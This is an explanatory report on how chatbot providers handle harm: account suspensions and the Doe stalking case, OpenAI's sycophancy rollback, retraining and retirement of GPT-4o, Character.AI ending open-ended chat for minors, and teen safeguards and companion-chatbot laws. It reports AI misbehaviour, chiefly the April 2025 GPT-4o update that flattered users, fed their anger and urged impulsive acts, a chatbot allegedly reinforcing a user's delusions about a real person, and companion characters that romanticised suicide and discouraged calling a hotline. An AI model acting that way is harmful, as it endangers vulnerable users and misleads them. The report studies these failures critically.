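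### What a harmless user loses

Wrongful suspensions are hard to document from outside because nobody can check a banned user's claim of innocence without the chats. The August email is unusual because the company itself wrote that the ban was wrong, although reversing it may have been the worse mistake.

The man's emails still show what a ban can take away. He had lost a paid subscription and access to what he considered his life's work. He had also told Doe that ChatGPT "did what no person did: it listened". Much of this rested on a delusion, but if OpenAI banned a lonely student by mistake, the student might lose the drafts of a real dissertation, the tool they use for paid work and their main source of comfort all at once.

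The provider can avoid some of this harm even when it has to block the account. It could let most users read and download their old chats, withholding only dangerous material, and refund the unused part of a subscription. The suspension notice could also include a helpline number for people who had been using the chatbot for support.

### Making a suspension correctable

In its August 2025 emails, OpenAI did some of what a fair process requires by naming the category of violation and offering an appeal. Within a day, it also corrected what it saw as an error. That speed would have helped a harmless user.

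However, the reasons OpenAI gave were too vague. A user who sees only "Mass Casualty Weapons" cannot tell which conversation caused the problem, so someone writing about medical statistics cannot explain the misunderstanding. A date and general subject would usually be enough, without the exact phrase, which could teach a dangerous user how to avoid detection. OpenAI was equally vague in the restoration email, where it said the deactivation was incorrect but not whether the detector had misread the chats or the penalty was too severe. Doe's lawyers take the email to mean that the violation still stood, though the more natural reading is that OpenAI had withdrawn the accusation.

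Human review matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, but it reduces users' privacy. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A provider can limit that intrusion by having trained staff read the accounts it may suspend or restore, whose users have the most at stake, and by recording who read them and why.

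Time limits protect both users and the people they might harm. If a suspension ends after seven days unless a reviewer renews it, an unanswered appeal cannot keep a harmless person out for months. When an account is restored, a later check can be scheduled too. European law already requires online platforms to give reasons for suspensions and handle complaints about them.

### When the warning comes from outside

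Doe told OpenAI that the man was sending ChatGPT's reports about her to people she knew, which the company could not learn from the chats alone. She gave his name and email address, offered further documents and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day from its general support address, in a message signed with only a first name. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it was carefully reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more.

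OpenAI may have had good privacy reasons not to discuss another person's account with her, so its silence does not prove that it ignored her. But Edelson PC says the account remained active and unrestricted until the firm demanded action in April 2026, five months later.

OpenAI could have checked her claim quickly. The man had sent its Trust and Safety team a link to one of the reports about ten weeks before she wrote. A reviewer who searched for his email address could have found that message, the weapons flag and the reversed ban together.

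Reports from outside are probably much better evidence than automatic flags. Even if four out of five people who reported a stalker were mistaken or lying, one report in five would be right, compared with about one flag in 11,000 in the earlier example of attack planning.

Some people lie, and others sincerely misjudge who the victim is. This man apparently believed that Doe had abused him, and he had official-looking documents to support his story. If every report led to an immediate suspension, he could have used the system against her. A report should therefore lead to a prompt human review, with a penalty only if the account or other evidence supports it.

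Anyone who reports danger should get a case number and a deadline for the decision. The provider could then confirm that it has finished its review without revealing what it found. Doe's lawsuit seeks similar internal procedures: prompt escalation of credible reports, a lasting record of earlier flags, and a written justification whenever staff reverse a flag.

Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, made a similar complaint about unanswered warnings when he sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Tech Observer, he alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025.

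### Between full access and a ban

The steps that OpenAI has described or taken differ a lot from one kind of danger to another.

| Problem | First step | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag in August 2025, according to the emails Doe quotes | immediate deactivation | an appeal |
| violence that reviewers consider serious enough for a ban | ban | an appeal, a block on other accounts and sometimes a police referral |
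| chats that show a fixation on violence, under the October 2026 plan | end of the chat | a temporary pause after several endings |
| Doe's stalking report in November 2025 | acknowledgement | nothing that she could see |

Only the October 2026 plan begins with a mild step and becomes stricter if the user repeats the behavior. In August 2025, the reviewer may have faced a man who was using ChatGPT to harass someone and was not building weapons. If so, full access was too lenient, and a permanent ban for mass-casualty weapons would have punished him for something he had not done.

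OpenAI could have restored the account with a warning that named its rule against harassment. The user might have taken this as more persecution, since he had already described the first flag as an accusation. But OpenAI instead apologized and told him it had been wrong, which Doe says strengthened the user's belief that he was right and everyone else was mistaken. OpenAI could also have restored his access with a neutral message that the review was continuing.

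OpenAI could also have limited what the account could do. Doe's lawyers suggest that ChatGPT could decline to characterise real, named people at all. Applying that rule to everyone would go too far. Marek, for example, could no longer get help with his letter about his dismissal, because it has to describe what his manager did. A narrower rule for this one account could have blocked diagnoses and numerical scores of private individuals. The man might have evaded the rule by leaving out Doe's name, but it would have made the reports harder to produce.

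A week's pause would have given OpenAI time to read more of the account's conversations. A break might also help someone who has been awake for days writing papers he cannot keep up with, though he could spend it using another chatbot.

The rule for when to act shows when a limited remedy is better than a ban. Suppose that restricting the account does 6 units of good if the user is dangerous and 1 unit of harm if not, while a ban does 10 units of good or 10 of harm. If p is the chance that the user is dangerous, the expected net good is 7p − 1 for the restriction and 20p − 10 for the ban. The restriction is better than both a ban and doing nothing when p is between about 14% and 69%. An unsure reviewer's estimate of p would usually fall in that range.

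Those 6 units of good depend on someone checking the account again after it is restored. A check four weeks later might have found the chat titled "Violence list expansion". Doe's report in November could then have gone to a reviewer who already knew the man's history.

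## Changing or withdrawing the model: GPT-4o

Doe's lawsuit is about one man's account, but it also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his beliefs. If a model reinforces delusions, locking out one user doesn't stop it from doing so with others, so the provider has to change or withdraw the model.

OpenAI both changed and withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many users loved for its warmth. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from 13 May 2024 to 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). It stayed available, with one interruption, until 13 February 2026.

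### A rollback in five days

Like safe-completion training, GPT-4o's training rewarded high-scoring answers. The score combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other training changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

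OpenAI missed the fault because none of its pre-launch checks tested for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' approval and launched anyway. That approval was a weak safeguard, because a model that has learned to please people will also please trial users.

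The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI did not have to identify any affected users.

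This rollback was an easy case, since the older version still existed and few people could have grown attached to the new one in a weekend. But a rollback can only remove faults that the update introduced. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so OpenAI probably restored the version that was in service when he died. The company also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

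OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would block a launch over a model's personality, even if users in a trial liked the model.

### Retraining the default model

A fault that was in the model from the start requires retraining. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and launched the new version on 3 October 2025. It first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors then helped by writing ideal answers, analysing the model's replies or rating their safety.

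The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which OpenAI describes as attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI measured the 65% to 80% fall in undesired replies in real traffic. It also had clinicians grade about 1,800 answers to difficult examples and ran automated tests on conversations chosen to make the model fail.

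| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August GPT-5 and new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The measured improvement depends a lot on OpenAI's method. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas clinicians found only 39% fewer bad answers. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain part of the gap. An automatic grader may also give a model higher scores for following the guides it was trained on, so the clinicians' figures probably better reflect what a distressed person would notice.

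Replies that meet OpenAI's standard can still be debatable. Platformer pointed to the company's sample answer for someone who prefers talking to AI over people. The answer encourages human connection but ends with a question about what makes talking to the model feel easier or better, which invites the person to keep chatting and to compliment the model.

### Removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that people protested under the hashtag #keep4o and that OpenAI brought the model back within days for paying subscribers. Users of the free version lost access permanently.

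OpenAI then tried to make its newer models more appealing to these users. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that a coming version would have a personality closer to what people liked about GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, the company gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o.

By then, OpenAI (2026) said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be about 900,000 people if the company meant 0.1% of its 900 million weekly users, but the true number was probably lower because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because most users no longer had the option.

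When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that newer models now had more of the warmth and creativity people wanted. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure. The case therefore shows how withdrawing a model affects its users, but it isn't an example of a company withdrawing a model because it was dangerous.

### Fixing the fault instead of punishing users

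When a model encourages delusions, banning the people it has misled punishes them for the model's mistakes and does nothing for the next person who starts the same conversation. Retraining changes the model for all of them, including people who never trigger a detector, and users can't get around it by opening a new chat or a second account.

But retraining is slow. The GPT-5 versions that OpenAI compared came out seven weeks apart, and that counts only the time between releases. A user in immediate danger still needs a better reply, a helpline or another person.

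Changing the model for everyone can also damage harmless uses. Some of the #keep4o protesters had built their work around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative. Providers can test for some side effects in advance. For example, Anthropic tests Claude on harmless questions about suicide prevention research as well as on messages from people in crisis, which can show whether a safer model has also become less useful.

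Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations, five times each. An AI grader scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was almost the same for GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while advice safety fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Advice safety measures whether the model avoids harmful advice and leaves professional matters to professionals.

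The models differed more in particular cases than on average. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But with a user having panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, against GPT-4o's 9.68. A newer model can therefore be better at detecting danger but worse at holding back when it should.

These results don't prove the protesters wrong. Keeman and Keeman used their own grading tool, and GPT-5-mini is a small model that many of the protesters would not have used. A scripted conversation also can't reproduce months of shared jokes and habits, which may be what people meant when they said the new model felt cold.

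### What attached users lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. Only 381 accounts wrote the 1,482 posts, so a fairly small group could have shaped the percentages.

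Losing the choice of model seems to have been a separate grievance. Of the posts that mentioned it, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not clearly more likely to express grief. OpenAI might therefore have avoided some of the anger by giving people time and a say, even if it could not have prevented the sadness.

Wu found a similar mixture of complaints over a longer period. Among 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, about 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement. Posts peaked around the February retirement, so two weeks' notice did not prevent the protest. Wu used an AI model to code the posts and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200, so the exact percentages could change.

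*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who described crying all morning over the loss of a friend. Such comments show that their writers felt real grief, but not how common that grief was or whether it made anyone ill.

In an earlier case, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after Italy's data protection authority objected that minors could reach sexual content. Companions that had been affectionate began to answer advances with a blunt request to change the subject. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February, before and after the change, in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*.

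Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). The negative share of posts had not risen over the same weeks of 2022, so the update probably caused much of the reaction. But the number of daily posts had quadrupled, and some of the change could come from distressed people posting more often or joining the forum to complain. People can also use these phrases without having a mental health problem. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described such struggles, and 24 linked them to the loss of the companion.

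De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. About half imagined an update that made their companion cold, and the rest imagined one that left it unchanged. Among those with a cold companion, the average mourning score was 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could switch back to the old version. Replika gave its existing users that option in March 2023. But it may be a poor remedy for a dangerous model, because the users most attached to the model are the most likely to switch back.

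*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) widens the question to 30 changes on 19 AI services. Half of the changes were made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. The researchers had enough Reddit data to model 19 of the changes, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They also tracked three unrelated forums to account for wider shifts in mood.

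After an average change, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had contained it before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The increase is uncertain, and the 95% range includes no change. The 10% rise in anxious language was a little more certain. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their chats or keep temporary access to the old model.

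The team also distinguished changes that took away something a relationship depended on from changes that only altered the relationship's quality. They put GPT-4o's removal in the first group and the April 2025 sycophancy update in the second. The odds of suicidal language rose about 46% more after changes in the first group. This is a reason to repair a model where possible instead of removing it.

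None of these studies can show clinical harm. They count words on public forums, where the most attached users are probably overrepresented, and they do not follow individual people or record diagnoses, hospital visits or deaths. The classifiers that Do and colleagues used could also misclassify grief or angry exaggeration as suicidal thinking. The findings justify preparing for distress when a model changes, but a company cannot use them to estimate how many people a withdrawal would make seriously ill.

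Better evidence would come from asking the same users about their mental health before and after a change. OpenAI could have done this with GPT-4o's remaining users in 2026, because it knew the retirement date in advance. Such a survey should also look for people who felt better afterwards, slept more or saw more of their friends, since they have little reason to post under #keep4o.

### When to change the model for everyone

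The rule for when to act also applies to changing a model, but with no detector to narrow the group, p is the base rate. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a change must help each of them about 670 times as much as it harms each other user. Retraining can meet this condition because it mostly affects sensitive conversations, and someone asking for a recipe will probably never notice. Retraining that made the model respond cautiously to every mention of death would fail it, because the model would become less useful to nurses, novelists and grieving relatives.

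The provider also needs to know that the model is causing harm, and incident reports alone may take too long to show it. Suppose that 800 users a week come to serious harm in connection with their chats, and that a bad update raises this by 10%. A company that heard of every case could probably notice the extra 80 within a week, because the weekly number would normally vary by only about 28. If it heard of one case in a hundred, it would need almost two years to collect equally strong evidence. Even then, an update that doubled the number of cases would stand out within about a week.

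Replaying conversations is much quicker. The company can give the old and new models the same few thousand difficult messages and have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the new model does worse, the company has traced the fault to the model without waiting for anyone to be hurt. It can then work on improving the answers, even though a replay can't show that a bad answer caused a particular death.

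The more disruptive a remedy is, the more evidence it should require. A single death with a transcript full of harmful replies is enough to justify replaying that conversation and editing the system prompt the same day. A rollback needs only modest evidence if people were content with the previous version last week. Retraining should wait until the fault appears across many different conversations, because a model trained to avoid one tragic case may start refusing harmless requests.

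Withdrawing a model needs the strongest evidence, ideally that retraining has failed or that a replacement is clearly safer. By October 2025 OpenAI had some such evidence about GPT-4o, because clinicians had found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o for more than three months afterwards and relied on routing sensitive messages to safer models. This spared users attached to GPT-4o a sudden loss, but left them dependent on a router to detect every dangerous message.

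If a company withdraws a model for safety reasons, doing it gradually would probably cause less harm than doing it suddenly. The company could give notice, let people export their chats, and offer a replacement with a similar tone but better judgement. If a severe fault is already hurting people, the company should route risky conversations elsewhere at once and apply the notice period only to harmless ones.

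### How newer models score

Retraining is never finished, because a new model can lose some of what the previous one learned. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, compares several versions by the percentage of answers that stayed within OpenAI's rules. AI models graded the answers, according to OpenAI's October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
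|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Mental health, including delusions | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% | 46.6% | 68.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% | 81.2% | 78.5% |

The October retraining greatly improved how GPT-5 Instant handled delusions but made no difference on the self-harm intent test. GPT-5.1 Instant then scored about six points lower on mental health and four points lower on emotional reliance. OpenAI had used feedback from GPT-4o's fans to shape GPT-5.1's personality, and the extra warmth may have contributed to the decline, though the scores alone can't show whether it did.

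GPT-5 Thinking's low mental health score also matters because OpenAI originally planned to send distressed users to a reasoning model like this one. Retraining the default model had not fixed the other models. A company that switches people between models therefore has to test each model on the conversations that model will receive.

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, so these scores no longer describe what people use. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. The improvement extends to serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, as with Marek's question about his medicines. The result is broad and doesn't show how much of the progress concerns self-harm, delusion or emotional reliance.

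Anthropic's recent results are less consistent. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing Claude.ai's system prompt and said it was also working on the problem in training. In July Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, though its replies were sometimes too long and too detailed.

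In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The system prompt again improved its handling of harmful requests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have updated their models since, and their tests use different conversations and standards, so the results cannot show which company's chatbot is safer for someone in crisis.

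Editing the system prompt is a fast remedy, as OpenAI found in April 2025, but it protects only the people who use that product. Claude.ai's system prompt doesn't apply to a companion app that another company builds on the same model. That company writes its own instructions, and its users may get the weaker behaviour that Anthropic found in testing. Only changing the model itself would reach both groups.

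### Other providers and home-made replacements

A user who dislikes a safer model can go elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it was retired. OpenAI made this easier by keeping GPT-4o available to developers through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu notes that the version closest to the one in ChatGPT disappeared from that interface on 17 February 2026, leaving an older version from November 2024.

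It is hard to tell how many people moved to another chatbot. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify, and Lai found few accounts of people switching. Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o and that another chatbot could not replace it. But people who quietly switched would have had little reason to keep posting about GPT-4o, so both studies may have missed them.

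A home-made version may lack the protections around ChatGPT, such as message routing, safety summaries and alerts to parents. The few people who build one could be among the most attached to the old model, and they may end up using it with fewer safeguards than before. OpenAI could reduce this risk by retiring a dangerous version of a model for developers on the same day as for everyone else.

Some protesters asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that they could run it themselves. That would have let them keep the model, but OpenAI would no longer have been able to correct it, because a developer can release a safer version of a downloaded model but can't make anyone install it.

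## Closing a service to a class of users: minors and companion chatbots

A provider can set a rule for a whole class of users, a step between banning one account and changing the model for everyone. Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, faced lawsuits and in late 2025 ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18. OpenAI faced similar lawsuits but kept teenagers on ChatGPT and restricted what it would do for them.

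### Why Character.AI closed its chats to minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Other families then alleged that the service had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

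After the lawsuits, Character.AI made safety changes, including pop-ups directing people to mental health resources, but it controlled individual chatbots poorly. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that shortly after Garcia sued, reporters found many characters devoted to suicide. Some profiles advertised skill in suicide prevention, yet the chats romanticised suicide, and one character discouraged a reporter from contacting a hotline.

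On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. The company also promised a new system for checking ages. Minors could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams, none of which involves a conversation that can continue for months.

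The company explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism objected that the announcement never mentioned the lawsuits. Still, the explanation is a good argument for a rule that covers a whole class of users. If the harm comes from a long, intimate relationship with a chatbot, a filter that catches every dangerous reply will not prevent it, and there may be no single message or chat where the provider should have stepped in.

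Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General says the rule was not a complete ban because minors kept access to other features, including Stories, and alleges that the service lacked parental controls and adequate content filtering. Character.AI told The Record that it had gone much further than the law required by removing open-ended chat for minors in the United States.

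### Losing a companion in four weeks

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the rule but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that when it took effect, some children might feel as if their best friend or boyfriend had just died. She noted that some suicidal behaviour had followed this kind of abrupt loss, and asked California's public health department to alert parents.

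Setzer's case, which did the most to bring about the rule, also supports her concern about how to carry it out. His mother took away his phone to punish him for misbehaving at school, and he became despondent. After his death, she interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

Character.AI replied that it had consulted experts in teenage online safety, announced the change widely and given minors lists of other forums and mental health resources. It gave four weeks' notice, more than the 15 days OpenAI later gave before retiring GPT-4o. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than ending access immediately but wanted a more gradual reduction. He also wanted the company to connect distressed children with clinicians and teach parents how to recognise dependence on a chatbot.

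The first step of the reduction, a two-hour daily limit, also affected users unevenly. Character.AI later told a court that its active users averaged about two hours a day on the service. If teenagers' use was similar, the limit would have changed nothing for a typical teenager on the first day, while one who usually chatted for six hours would have lost four hours at once. A limit set as a share of each person's usual time would have been gentler on the heaviest users, who were probably the most attached.

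Character.AI could also have closed open-ended chat to new under-18 accounts immediately and given existing ones several months, since a teenager who is just signing up has no companion to lose. This would have left some attached teenagers exposed to the chatbots for longer, so it would have made sense only with much closer monitoring of their chats.

### What has happened since

The phase-out seems to have taken longer than planned. Character.AI's new chief executive said in a sworn declaration of October 2026 that the company had restricted minors for several months before eliminating their access. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the declaration, which also gives a figure of about 12 million monthly users.

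A year earlier the company had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than 10% of them said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Even if all of those users left, they would account for less than 2 million of the fall. Either many adults left too, or far more users were minors than had said so. The two figures may also count users differently, and the declaration does not include the date when the company measured the later one.

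Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but the rule was probably not the main cause. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs, and it said lawsuits and regulators had deterred investors. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would shut the platform down if no buyer offered to keep it running, which would mean adults lost their companions too.

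No published study seems to cover what happened to the teenagers who lost access, so nobody outside the company can say how many felt better, became distressed or moved to another chatbot. Character.AI chose the date itself, so it could have surveyed its users before and after, as OpenAI could have with GPT-4o.

The rule also left the teenagers' old conversations on the company's servers. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that 2.1 million US accounts had declared an age under 18, and that the states believe the company may have recorded many other children's data as adult data. The states want any buyer to introduce effective age checks, which suggests they do not trust the current ones.

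A newly formed company has offered $10 million for Character.AI and its data, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general object and that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale. A provider that closes its service to minors could keep their chats out of such a sale by letting them download the chats and then deleting its own copies.

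### Keeping teenagers on a restricted ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company tries to enrol young users automatically. The model can still help with algebra, but it is more cautious about graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, risky viral challenges, extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting.

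OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would be like telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure shows what teenagers would lose under a total ban, but it is little guide to risk, since a teenager can get help with an essay and confide in the same chatbot later that day.

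Critics reply that minors got access before protections were in place. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind argues that companies should find out whether a technology does harm before releasing it to a whole population. *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (TechRepublic, 2026) notes that the age system can be wrong and that the safeguards cannot make every answer appropriate. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, which OpenAI has since joined, tested the earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager and found delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the new version.

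Despite their different approaches, both companies want to keep teenagers from treating a chatbot as a partner, and OpenAI says ChatGPT should not replace real-world relationships. ChatGPT has many other uses, so OpenAI can remove romantic role-play for teenagers and still offer them a useful product. Character.AI's main product was the relationship, so removing it for minors left little of what had drawn them in.

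The weapons limits announced in October 2026 go further than the rest of the teen service because they apply even without any sign of violent intent. OpenAI is applying a rule to a whole class of users, but through one of the mildest remedies, a partial answer. A young hunter or a student writing a history essay loses some information and keeps everything else. Constantin reports that, in the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. The company evidently thinks a user's age matters when the subject is weapons, but not when it is past attacks.

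### What parents learn

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off voice or image generation, and turn off saved memories. They cannot read the chats. They receive warnings about possible self-harm and, since July 2026, alerts from OpenAI about accounts deactivated over violence.

A parent who is notified that OpenAI has closed their child's ChatGPT account for violent threats can ask questions, look for weapons in the house or call a doctor. Vidhya Ramalingam, whose violence-prevention organisation Moonshot advised OpenAI, calls such a notice a critical first step if it gives the parent a way to get more context. Without that context, a parent may punish a child who was writing a horror story.

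OpenAI also sends the alert late, after the account is gone. The planned alerts for temporary pauses could reach parents earlier. Neither kind helps if the teenager has opened a second account without telling their parents. An alert could also make home more dangerous for a child whose parent is violent.

It is unclear how reliably the alerts work. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a test in which two of four linked parents received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, the true failure rate could be from about 7% to 93%. A larger test would be easy to run, and the result would matter a lot because parents who expect a warning may stop checking for themselves.

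### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI uses the age a person gives or verifies, and otherwise estimates it. According to TechRepublic, the estimate draws on the general topics a person discusses, the hours at which they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long the account has existed. The system keeps checking new signals and can move someone to the teen service later. OpenAI's stated policy is to apply the teenage safeguards when the system is unsure of a person's age.

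That policy treats many adults as teenagers. Suppose 10% of 900 million weekly users are teenagers, and the system recognises 90% of them and 95% of adults.

| | Placed in the teen service | Given the adult service |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers (90 million) | 81 million | 9 million |
| Adults (810 million) | 40.5 million | 769.5 million |

A third of the people in the teen service would be adults. That is still a far smaller share of mistakes than among the people flagged by the suicide detector in the earlier example, because teenagers are much more common than people in crisis. But the system predicts only age, and nearly all of the 81 million teenagers it placed correctly would be in no danger either. Most of the people it restricts would therefore not need the restrictions.

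Adults whom the system misclassifies as minors can confirm their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. This takes most people a few minutes. Someone who has no documents or fears surveillance, as Marek does, may refuse and would then have to accept a service designed for 15-year-olds.

Mistaking an adult for a teenager is also more likely to be corrected than the reverse, because the adult has a reason to complain about getting teenage answers, while a teenager who gets adult answers has good reason to keep quiet. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, asked how accurate the system would need to be when a mistake can mean treating a 13-year-old as an adult. OpenAI has still not published an error rate that would let outsiders answer that question.

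Minors need little skill to evade age limits. The simplest way is to give a false date of birth, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns is easy to do on Character.AI. Minors can also borrow an adult's account. A service can estimate age from behaviour, which may contradict a false birth date, but this doesn't help much when a parent and child share an account. It also requires analysing every user's habits to find the minority who are under age.

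Displacement may be a larger problem than evasion, because a teenager who loses a companion on one service can look for another on a service with weaker checks. Similarly, Vaishnavi J argues that a teenager who admits to being lonely and gets a flat refusal may look for comfort somewhere riskier. In a survey cited by TechRepublic, a third of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a real person for an important conversation. Sending those teenagers away without offering them anyone else to talk to could leave them worse off.

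### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must keep a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

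New York's companion law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. It likewise requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the person to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users of every age that the companion is not human.

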